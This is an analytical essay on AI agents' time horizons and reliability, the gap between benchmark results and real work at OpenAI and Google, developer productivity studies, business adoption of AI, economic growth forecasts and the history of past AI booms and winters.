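So the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5 it was less than a tenth, with an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum commenter tdko lists 25 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, and 20 minutes and 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. Between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than tripled, while the 80% horizon rose by seven minutes.

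A steady risk of failure per minute is therefore the wrong model. Tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. An AI model can fail a ten-minute task of a kind it handles badly and finish a four-hour task of a kind it has practised, so its success rate falls only slowly as tasks get longer. Because this decline is gradual, the model reaches very high success rates only on very short tasks. The table compares the steady-risk model with the logistic curve that passes through Claude Opus 4.5's two figures.

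| Success rate | Task length with steady risk | Task length on Claude Opus 4.5's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 44 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 95% | 21 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 7 seconds |

The last three rows are extrapolations, and a few faulty tasks could produce figures that low. The 80% horizon can also rise quickly. When GPT-5 came out, tdko noted that a fast-growth curve from *AI 2027* put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, and couldn't see how any model would get there from GPT-5's 25 minutes. In early 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR had changed its tasks since the GPT-5 estimate, so part of the increase may come from that change.

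How much reliability matters depends on the cost of checking. Suppose a task takes a person one hour, checking an AI's attempt takes k hours, and the person redoes the task whenever the attempt fails. The person then spends an average of

k + (1 − p)

hours on it, so delegating saves time whenever p is greater than k. With six minutes of checking, a model that succeeds half the time cuts an hour's work to 36 minutes. People can get a lot of use out of agents that often fail.

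That calculation holds only if checking catches every failure. If it catches nine in ten, a model with an 80% success rate still leaves mistakes in 2% of all tasks. A team writing internal software could probably tolerate that, but a hospital pharmacy couldn't. The model would have to succeed 99% of the time to get down to one mistake in a thousand tasks with the same checks.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

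METR designs its own tasks, while OpenAI's internal figures come from whatever its researchers asked coding agents to do. In September, OpenAI explained that it used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long each would take a person. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. People had stepped in to help at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months.

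According to OpenAI's November update, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The rates for different kinds of work come from OpenAI, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

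| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25% |

Agents do best at watching and explaining, and worst at building systems that other people will depend on. Some of the difference may come from task length.

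In September, OpenAI also announced that it had built an automated research intern, by which it meant a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is compatible with a 35% success rate on much shorter tasks only because an intern can ask for help and try again.

OpenAI's researchers still value the agents highly. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. In a separate survey, the median answer was that keeping the agents for three months was worth losing 40% of the team's staff or 30% of its computing power. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers are consistent with agents being useful even when people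 have to check their work.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam converts the success rates to METR's scale. By his reading, agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Google published a similar chart, covering a single period, when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index are about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. He adds that the original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100 times too high.

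### How much of the gap is real

Part of the gap may come from comparing people with different levels of experience. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam mentions an estimate that a specialist could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume such a specialist, a task that METR counts as nine hours might count as less than one hour for OpenAI, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold. OpenAI describes its measure only as the "estimated time a human would take", without specifying whether that human is a specialist.

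The nine-hour figure is also uncertain, because it comes from applying a rule of thumb to models that METR did not measure. The four hours that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview are 15 times as long as OpenAI's 16 minutes.

Some tasks fail no matter how good the model is, because the researcher asked for something vague or impossible or because the agent's tools broke. If 15% of tasks fail for these reasons, an overall success rate of 80% requires 94% on the rest. Naam has already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such failures, so his critics can't adjust for them again to argue that the gap is smaller.

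Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. The success rate understates what agents could do with ordinary work if researchers do the easy jobs themselves and delegate the ones they are stuck on, but overstates it if they have learned to delegate only what agents do well. OpenAI warned that changes in delegation may explain part of the improvement since March, as Infobae notes.

Even if expert speed explains most of the gap, METR's tasks leave out much of what makes work hard. In his critique in Transformer, Nathan Witkin quotes METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work. None of them involves other agents, and few punish mistakes or require the model to economise on a limited resource. Lee adds that in real workplaces the goal may change halfway through a job, and people may disagree afterwards about whether it went well.

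Companies can also train for the kinds of tasks METR uses. *How to game the METR plot* points out that few of the tasks lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, and that most of those were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering, for which a developer could buy or generate extra training data.

OpenAI's researchers didn't write their requests to suit a benchmark, and the agents' success rate on those requests rose in the same year as the test scores. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

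The gap is much wider for some other kinds of work. METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A task's length also doesn't always predict its difficulty for a model. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs with real prices, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price, which should generally rise with its length, and a model's chance of completing it.

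When horizons first reached an hour, Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* considered why people still wrote their own emails, most of which take far less than an hour. One of its main answers was that horizons differ between kinds of task. It reported that on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks with a median human time of 112 seconds, people scored about 73% and the best systems of the time a little over 40%. Yet those systems could find information in long texts that would take most people days to read.

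### Work that needs judgement

METR's November report shows the same unevenness within research. Newsroom America reports that the models failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks and called for much more work of this kind.

At OpenAI, people still supply most of the main research ideas, though this may be changing. According to Infobae, the pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Another said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they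 named. TechRadar reports that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, which makes checking slower and less certain.

The best-known test of office work outside AI research is GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025 with tasks from 44 occupations. Expert graders compared the work of models and professionals without knowing which was which. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to matching the professionals, and that OpenAI's models went from winning about 10% of comparisons to 35% in a year. The models did best when the prompt contained everything they needed. They seemed weaker in occupations that depend on building relationships or working out what a client really wants. Those models are more than a year old, so the scores are out of date, but giving a model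 all the relevant context is still a large part of the job.

### Does AI make developers faster?

A model that can't finish a job alone may still help the person doing it. METR tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who each worked on about 15 tasks from their own open-source projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the developers believed AI had cut the time by 20%.

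Willison, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, suspects that AI tools have a steep learning curve. More than half of the developers had never used Cursor, the main AI tool in the trial, and the one with over 50 hours of Cursor experience got faster. Nate Rush, who worked on the trial, replied that earlier studies had found speed-ups among people with no more experience than the developers in this one. He thinks several causes combined to slow the developers down. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and developers slowed down most on the tasks they knew best. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

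The 19% figure is for tools that are now nearly two years old. But the developers' estimates were off by almost 40 percentage points, which is still a good reason to distrust people's reports of how much AI helps them.

METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but developers held back the tasks they most wanted to use AI for. Bowley (2026) adds in *METR's developer productivity research* that measurement is also harder because people now work differently when they use AI. A developer who starts three agents and reviews something else while they run has no simple completion time for each task. Bowley warns against posts that present the follow-up as proof of an 18% gain. METR thinks AI helps developers more than it did in early 2025 but can't say reliably by how much.

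Technical workers in METR's survey reported larger gains in speed than in value, but the survey also has weaknesses. The 349 respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. The median respondent would have given up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers receive much of the benefit.

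METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two had public work it could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted the claims of two more and lacked the information to judge another two. The seventh seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected the gain was in quantity or speed rather than value.

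### Is the gap closing?

A forecast of the 2030s depends less on the size of today's gap than on whether it is changing. If AI improves as fast at real work as it does on tests, the gap is only a delay. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months if horizons double every four months. Naam accepts this, and notes that even a 100-fold gap is only seven doublings. His more important claim is that the gap is widening, which he bases on OpenAI's 80% horizon growing much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

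Earlier evidence suggested that the gap between test results and real work was holding steady. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* rated tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as mistakes that can't be undone and no easy way to tell whether an attempt has succeeded. Messiness lowered models' performance more than people's, but models improved about as quickly on the messy tasks as on the neat ones.

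OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check of Naam's claim. This involves treating the two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and drawing the kind of logistic curve METR uses through the two results for March, then another through those for October.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
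| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The second row is uncertain because it extends the curve far below the two-hour tasks. Its close match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since his figure includes an upward adjustment. Still, the two rows suggest that both sides are partly right. At a 50% success rate, AI is improving nearly as fast on real research tasks as on METR's tests, but at 80% it is falling well behind on the real tasks.

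Bad requests can't explain this if their share stayed the same, because they would have lowered the 80% horizon in March as well as in October. But their share may have grown if researchers came to trust the agents with vaguer and harder requests. Or the agents may have improved mainly at work they could already partly do, while still failing at other work.

The next table projects the 80% horizon forward from 16 minutes in October 2026 to show when agents would complete longer research tasks 80% of the time.

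| Length of task | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 19 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working day | 2028 | 2029 | 2034 |
| One working week | 2029 | 2031 | 2038 |
| One working month | 2029 | 2032 | 2041 |

If OpenAI's estimates assume very fast experts and the true starting point is therefore 160 minutes, the dates in the first column move forward by about a year and those in the last by about five. For month-long tasks, the fastest and slowest growth rates give dates 12 years apart. Seven months of data from one company can't justify choosing the last column, but they make it risky to assume that reliability at work will keep up with the trend in METR's chart.

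OpenAI could find out which explanation is right by keeping a sample of requests from March out of its training data and testing each new model on that sample. If the 80% horizon on those requests doubled every four or five months, the slow growth would mostly reflect researchers making harder requests. If it hardly rose, that would mean the agents are becoming reliable much more slowly than their test scores suggest.

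## How fast organisations take AI up, and what shows in output

Even a reliable AI system does little for a firm's output until the firm changes how it works. Economists have studied this delay with earlier technologies and offer two complementary explanations, one based on how long it takes to rebuild a workplace and the other on how statisticians count the cost of doing so.

### Factories, shafts and the J-curve

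*The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David, used the history of electricity to explain why computers had not raised productivity. The first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half only around 1920.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand near the shafts, even if that didn't suit the order of the work, and all the shafts turned even when only a few machines were running. At first, owners kept this layout and used electric motors to turn the shafts, which saved a little energy. Later they put a small motor on every machine. They could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order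 of the work and stop one without stopping the others.

Few owners would scrap a working factory to get these benefits, and few architects and engineers knew how to design the new kind. The change had to wait until old buildings wore out, power got cheaper and more people learned to design the new factories. David linked about half the speed-up in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the spread of electric motors.

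*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains why measured productivity can follow a J-shaped path, falling before it rises, when firms adopt a new technology. National accounts treat a new machine as an investment, but they mostly miss the time a firm spends retraining staff and redesigning procedures. In an invented example, a firm has 100 employees who each make one unit a day. For a year, ten of them redesign the work around AI. Output falls to 90 units with the same staff, so measured productivity drops by 10%, although the ten people are building something valuable. If the new process then lets all 100 make 120 units, measured productivity jumps by a third. That overstates the true gain of 20%, just as the earlier figure overstated the loss.

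Counting the hidden investment tied to computers and software put US productivity at the end of 2017 about 16% above the official level.

The J-curve is easy to misuse, because a technology that never raises productivity also starts with a dip. It explains weak productivity figures well only if firms are visibly spending time and money on reorganisation and those that started early are becoming more productive than the rest.

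### How many firms use AI

The best official source for the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share saying yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, and the reported share jumped because of the new question, not because of adoption. On this broader question, Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows a rise from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026.

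The wording has since changed again. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that an executive order made the bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", while noting the old name. In the next results, the share of businesses that did not know whether they used AI rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Nobody has established that the new name caused the rise. The share saying yes dipped to 24.2%, then reached 25.0% in the survey up to 1 November.

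Other surveys give much higher figures, mostly because they count different things. The table includes results from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper; *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026); and *Firm Data on AI*, a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). The payments data come from Ramp, a financial platform with more than 85,000 business customers, as reported by Inc. Russia (2026).

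| Who is counted | Share using AI | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses with employees | 25% | November 2026 |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | 32% | around the end of 2025 |
| US businesses with 250 or more employees | 41% | six-survey average to October 2026 |
| Individuals using generative AI for work | about 41% | November 2025 |
| Ramp's customers, by payments for AI | 57% | October 2026 |
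| Firms in the four-country executive survey | 69% | published February 2026 |

The headline Census figure gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a bank, and most businesses are very small. Use is higher at businesses with 250 or more employees, where it rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October, according to Willison. The employment-weighted figure is better for judging how many people work somewhere that uses AI, but it doesn't distinguish a firm that used AI to draft one advertisement from one that used it to rebuild its customer service.

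Measures of how deeply firms use AI are much lower. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. The median Ramp customer spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October, while the median among the top 1% of spenders was about $10,200. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses that had been through the bank's training programme, in which 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. That group is not representative, but the gap is probably typical.

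The Census survey also found little effect on jobs. In its supplement covering November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3% of businesses said AI had increased their total employment over the past six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and 95.7% reported no change. About 18% of businesses were using AI at the time, so if only users reported changes, roughly a quarter of them saw one. That would be a fairly large effect on the firms involved, but the increases and decreases almost cancel out.

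### What the laboratories' revenue adds

AI companies' sales suggest much faster adoption. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, Anthropic's October prospectus for its stock-market listing shows revenue of $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* gives $11.56 billion for the second quarter, so revenue more than doubled from the first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that growth slowed in the third quarter and expects it to pick up again.

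These figures vary in reliability. US rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus of this kind, so an auditor should have checked the figures up to 2025. The rules don't require an audit of the half-year accounts, although a company is legally liable for what it files. The "annualised" figures in the press are less reliable because they scale up a recent month or so to a full year. Anthropic left its own annualised figure blank in the filing. The two conflicting press figures for OpenAI are also annualised, and the higher one comes from unnamed sources.

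Anthropic's accounts are still strong evidence that some customers find AI worth paying for. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026, up from just over 950 a year earlier. They include more than half of the Fortune 500.

But the revenue comes from a narrow group of customers. Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Ramp's chief economist estimates that about 1% of the firms in its sample account for 80% of the sample's spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Many of the heavy spenders are technology firms, financial firms and start-ups funded by venture capital. A start-up that spends its investors' money on Claude expects a return but may not have earned one yet.

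The surveys and the revenue are compatible because a few firms use AI intensively and most use it a little. Four quarters at Anthropic's second-quarter revenue would total about $46 billion, or 0.15% of US GDP, and some of those sales are abroad. Even if customers gained several times what they paid, the effect on national output would be hard to detect.

Revenue can also grow more slowly than use. Ramp found that the average price of processing a million tokens fell by 21% in October. If competition keeps pushing prices down, AI could do far more work in 2030 without its makers earning much more.

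### From more code to more software

Software firms adopted AI early and intensively, so they are the best place to look for gains in output. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company. The company's technology chief had told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues normally review before it is merged. Staff had unlimited use of paid AI tools, so the company was an unusually favourable case.

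By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Some of that rise may have had other causes that affected the whole company. To estimate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier record and with colleagues whose AI use had not changed that month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at 14% to 18%, and neither result was clearly distinguishable from zero. The researchers think those methods understate an effect that grows with use.

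The gain was about 12% when a developer started using AI, and in one set of estimates it grew from 51% after three months to 99% after nine. The J-curve would predict this growth if people needed time to learn, and the result is far better than the slowdown METR measured among experienced developers in early 2025. But models also improved over those months, and the study couldn't separate the effect of better models from the effect of learning.

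AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain was not statistically significant. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. Still, the pattern resembles the one in David's factories, where the gains came mostly in new buildings.

Review became the bottleneck. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company passed much of this work to AI. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. The proportion of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, which is somewhat reassuring about quality, but the study did not measure whether the extra code was useful.

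Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced output further, to the finished product, in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers on which Narayanan and Kapoor rely. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives the combined effect of automatic code completion, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone.

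| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues also checked four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose by varying amounts, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be of poor quality, or users may need longer to find them, and we can't tell which from the data. The study also excludes software that companies write for internal use, where AI may help more.

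Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that one is useless without a matching amount of the other. For one stage of production, with equal weights chosen for illustration, their formula becomes

Y = (½A^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

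Here A is the code AI helps to write, H is the human effort spent on reviewing and finishing it, and Y is the result. All three start at 1. Doubling the code alone raises the result by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. Doubling both the code and the human effort would double the result.

The conclusion depends on people continuing to do the later steps. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI was already reviewing 84% of changes by the end of the study. If automated review proves good enough, H is no longer fixed and the limit rises. Otherwise, the company will later have to deal with problems in code that nobody understood.

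### The formula behind low economic forecasts

Low forecasts of AI's effect on the economy mostly come from a simple multiplication:

gain in productivity ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

The economist Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel Prize that year, applied it in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He started from an estimate that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, which left 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments with chatbots suggested a saving of 27% on labour, or about 15% of total costs. The result was

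0.046 × 0.15 ≈ 0.7%

This was the gain for the whole decade, or about 0.07% a year.

The multiplication is sound for small changes, but the inputs are out of date. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, where firms often had to pay for a custom system, whereas a language model is ready to use for many tasks. The savings figure came from chatbots of 2022 and 2023, before agents could do multi-step work. The next table shows how much the answer depends on the inputs. Only the first row is Acemoglu's.

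| Share of tasks affected | Cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 15% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 20% | 15% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 30% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 40% | 16% | 1.5% |

The executives in the four-country survey expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years. That is about twice the gain Acemoglu estimates, in less than a third of the time, but still modest. The figure in the third row would be about as large as the rise in productivity growth during the computer boom of the late 1990s, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* puts at 0.6 percentage points.

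The formula leaves out new products and faster science, which could raise growth for much longer than a one-off cut in costs. It also leaves out gains from reorganising whole firms, which were the main benefit of electricity. These omissions make its estimate too low, but bottlenecks can make it too high, because a saving on one task is worth less when people still have to do the next one at the old speed. For example, software releases have risen by only 30%, so using the fall in the cost of writing code in the formula would overestimate the gain from AI.

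### What economists and AI experts expect

The institute's figures accompany the most detailed survey on the subject, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). The survey covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents gave probabilities for three levels of AI progress by 2030, then forecast the US economy under each. The growth figures in the table are medians reported in Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

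| Progress by 2030 | What AI can do | Economists' probability | Annual growth economists expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day | 39% | 2.0% by 2050 |
| Moderate | Five-day coding tasks; partly independent research laboratories | 47% | 2.8% by 2050 |
| Rapid | Outperforms all software engineers; runs firms like a competent chief executive | 14% | 3.3% by 2030, 3.5% by 2050 |

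The groups barely differed on the pace of AI progress. AI experts gave slow progress a 38% chance, the public 41% and superforecasters 45%, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). The groups differed more on how fast the economy would grow if progress were rapid. In that case, AI experts expected annual growth of 3.7% by 2030 and 5.3% by 2050. An economy growing at 5.3% doubles in about 13 years, compared with 20 years at the 3.5% economists expected.

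The expected near-term effects are small. A newsletter article, *How fast is AI going to develop*, reports that all the groups expected almost no extra growth from slow progress, and only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points from moderate progress over the next five years. When no particular scenario was assumed, the median forecast was 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in typical official and private forecasts.

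The survey closed before most of 2026's models appeared, and AI already seems better at software than its slow scenario describes. In METR's November measurements, recent models finished some tasks that take a person a work week, which is the moderate scenario's level for coding, but not as reliably as an employer would want. The scenarios also cover robots, novels and management, so coding alone isn't enough to tell which is closest.

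Ruling out slow AI progress would raise the economists' growth forecast for 2050 only from about 2.6% a year to about 3.0%. The first figure weights their forecast for each scenario by its probability, and the second drops the slow scenario and rescales the probabilities of the other two. Averaging medians like this is crude, but the result agrees with Karger and colleagues' finding that most of the disagreement among experts came from different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and little from different beliefs about how soon it would arrive.

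The economists gave familiar reasons for expecting so little, including the decades electricity took to spread, the time it takes to build power plants and an ageing population. They were also very unsure. Assuming rapid AI progress, their 80% range for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%.

### Is slow adoption evidence about capability?

The share of firms using AI is very weak evidence of whether AI is improving. Between November 2025 and October 2026 the Census figure rose by about seven percentage points, while the best models went from completing tasks of a few hours to completing tasks of days. If the models had stopped improving in November 2025, adoption would probably have grown about as much, since most firms hadn't yet made full use of the models they had. It is therefore a mistake to cite low adoption as a sign of a plateau or rising adoption as a sign of progress.

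Slow adoption does count against the strong claim that AI is already a drop-in worker. A firm could put such a system into an existing job without redesigning anything, so it would avoid most of the delays factories faced when they adopted electricity. Firms hire new people within weeks when it's profitable. Most firms instead spend only a few dollars per employee on AI, which suggests that today's systems still need a lot of reorganisation around them, or that they can't yet do most jobs. Spending may also be low partly because managers haven't noticed what the newest models can do.

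The simple adoption rate will not show which position is right by 2030 either. If adoption keeps growing at the past year's pace, about 58% of US businesses will be using AI in October 2030. An S-curve through the same two data points gives about 71%. According to Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026), the OECD expects around 45% of firms in its member countries, and more than 80% of large ones, to be using AI by the end of the decade. All three main positions are consistent with any of these numbers, so depth of use, prices and output are better indicators.

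| Position | What would support it by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Measured expectations | Most firms use AI, but the large gains are in the minority that reorganised; US growth stays between 2% and 3% while models keep improving |
| Levelling off | Buyers stop paying extra for the newest models because older, cheaper ones do the same work; gains come from better use of existing systems |
| Continued or accelerating progress | Firms hand whole functions to AI with little redesign; output per hour in software, finance and professional services grows by 10% a year or more; US growth passes 4% |

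These thresholds are judgements. Economic growth is the least useful of the three signs because recessions and investment booms also affect it. Building many data centres can raise GDP even if the AI they run achieves little. Output per hour in office work is a better sign, although statisticians measure it poorly in services and it would be held down at first by the J-curve effect.

The most direct sign of a plateau would be that the newest models no longer cost more than older ones, but fierce competition could also remove that premium. Buyers could find out which had happened by trying the new and old models on the same work. If the new model did clearly better at the same price, competition would be the reason. If there were no difference in either price or work, that would be good evidence that capability had levelled off, however many firms were using AI by then.

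## What past AI booms and other technologies show

Researchers have promised thinking machines since the 1950s, and funding for AI and interest in it have collapsed before. Sceptics cite these collapses, known as AI winters, as a reason to expect another. But a promise can fail because the technology doesn't work, because it arrives decades late, or because it works but few people can make good use of it. Late or little-used inventions are poor evidence that today's methods will stop improving.

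### From Simon's forecasts to the Lighthill report

By 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, had a program that could find proofs of theorems. In a speech they wrote together, quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Simon predicted that within ten years computers would win the world chess championship, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. In 1960 he went further and said that machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation in "much less than 25 years".

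In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI research to help it decide what to fund. In his survey, published in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), he found that speech recognition worked only for tiny vocabularies and that machine translation had produced very little despite enormous spending. Yet respected scientists were still writing to him that all-purpose machine intelligence was possible in the 1980s.

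Lighthill's main explanation was the combinatorial explosion. Many programs solved problems by searching through possible sequences of steps. With ten options at each step, there are 10^n possible sequences of n steps, so a computer 1,000 times as fast can search only three steps further. Programs did well only when people had built in detailed knowledge of a narrow subject. DENDRAL, for example, worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements.

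This was a failure of capability that faster computers alone would not have fixed. But Lighthill also wrote that handwriting recognition appeared "completely out of reach", and by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks developed by Yann LeCun and his colleagues to read cheques. Lighthill correctly judged the methods he reviewed but underestimated what other methods could do, much like the people who have said since 2022 that AI progress had hit a wall.

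AI research kept growing in the 1970s, although British research and some elite American laboratories suffered. Membership of the main American interest group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Popular histories say Lighthill's report helped to start a first AI winter, from 1974 to 1980, but the historian Thomas Haigh disputes this in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM. He writes that Britain's Science Research Council wanted to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory, in Edinburgh, and that American funding changed partly because Congress restricted military research.

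### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

The next AI winter, which nobody disputes, followed a boom in the 1980s, when companies rushed to buy expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who led the approach, claimed that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a high-functioning professional. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that would reason, converse and translate. Feigenbaum presented the project as a threat to argue for public money in the United States. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, then started a programme that included a self-driving military vehicle.

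Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used XCON, the most famous expert system, to work out the parts needed for each customer's computer. XCON started with 480 rules. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved over $40 million a year, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. But by 1989, the company had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems.

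Even if each person maintaining DEC's expert systems cost $100,000 a year, the total would have been about $6 million, so the systems were probably still worth having. Most companies couldn't expect savings as large as DEC's, and they struggled to find people with the skills to maintain the rules in programs that were themselves meant to replace scarce experts. The companies that made special computers for AI failed instead because ordinary workstations became as good and cost less.

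DARPA abandoned its vehicle at the end of 1987, and the Fifth Generation project ended without reaching its main goals. In 1984, Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, had described almost exactly this outcome as a worst case that he thought unlikely.

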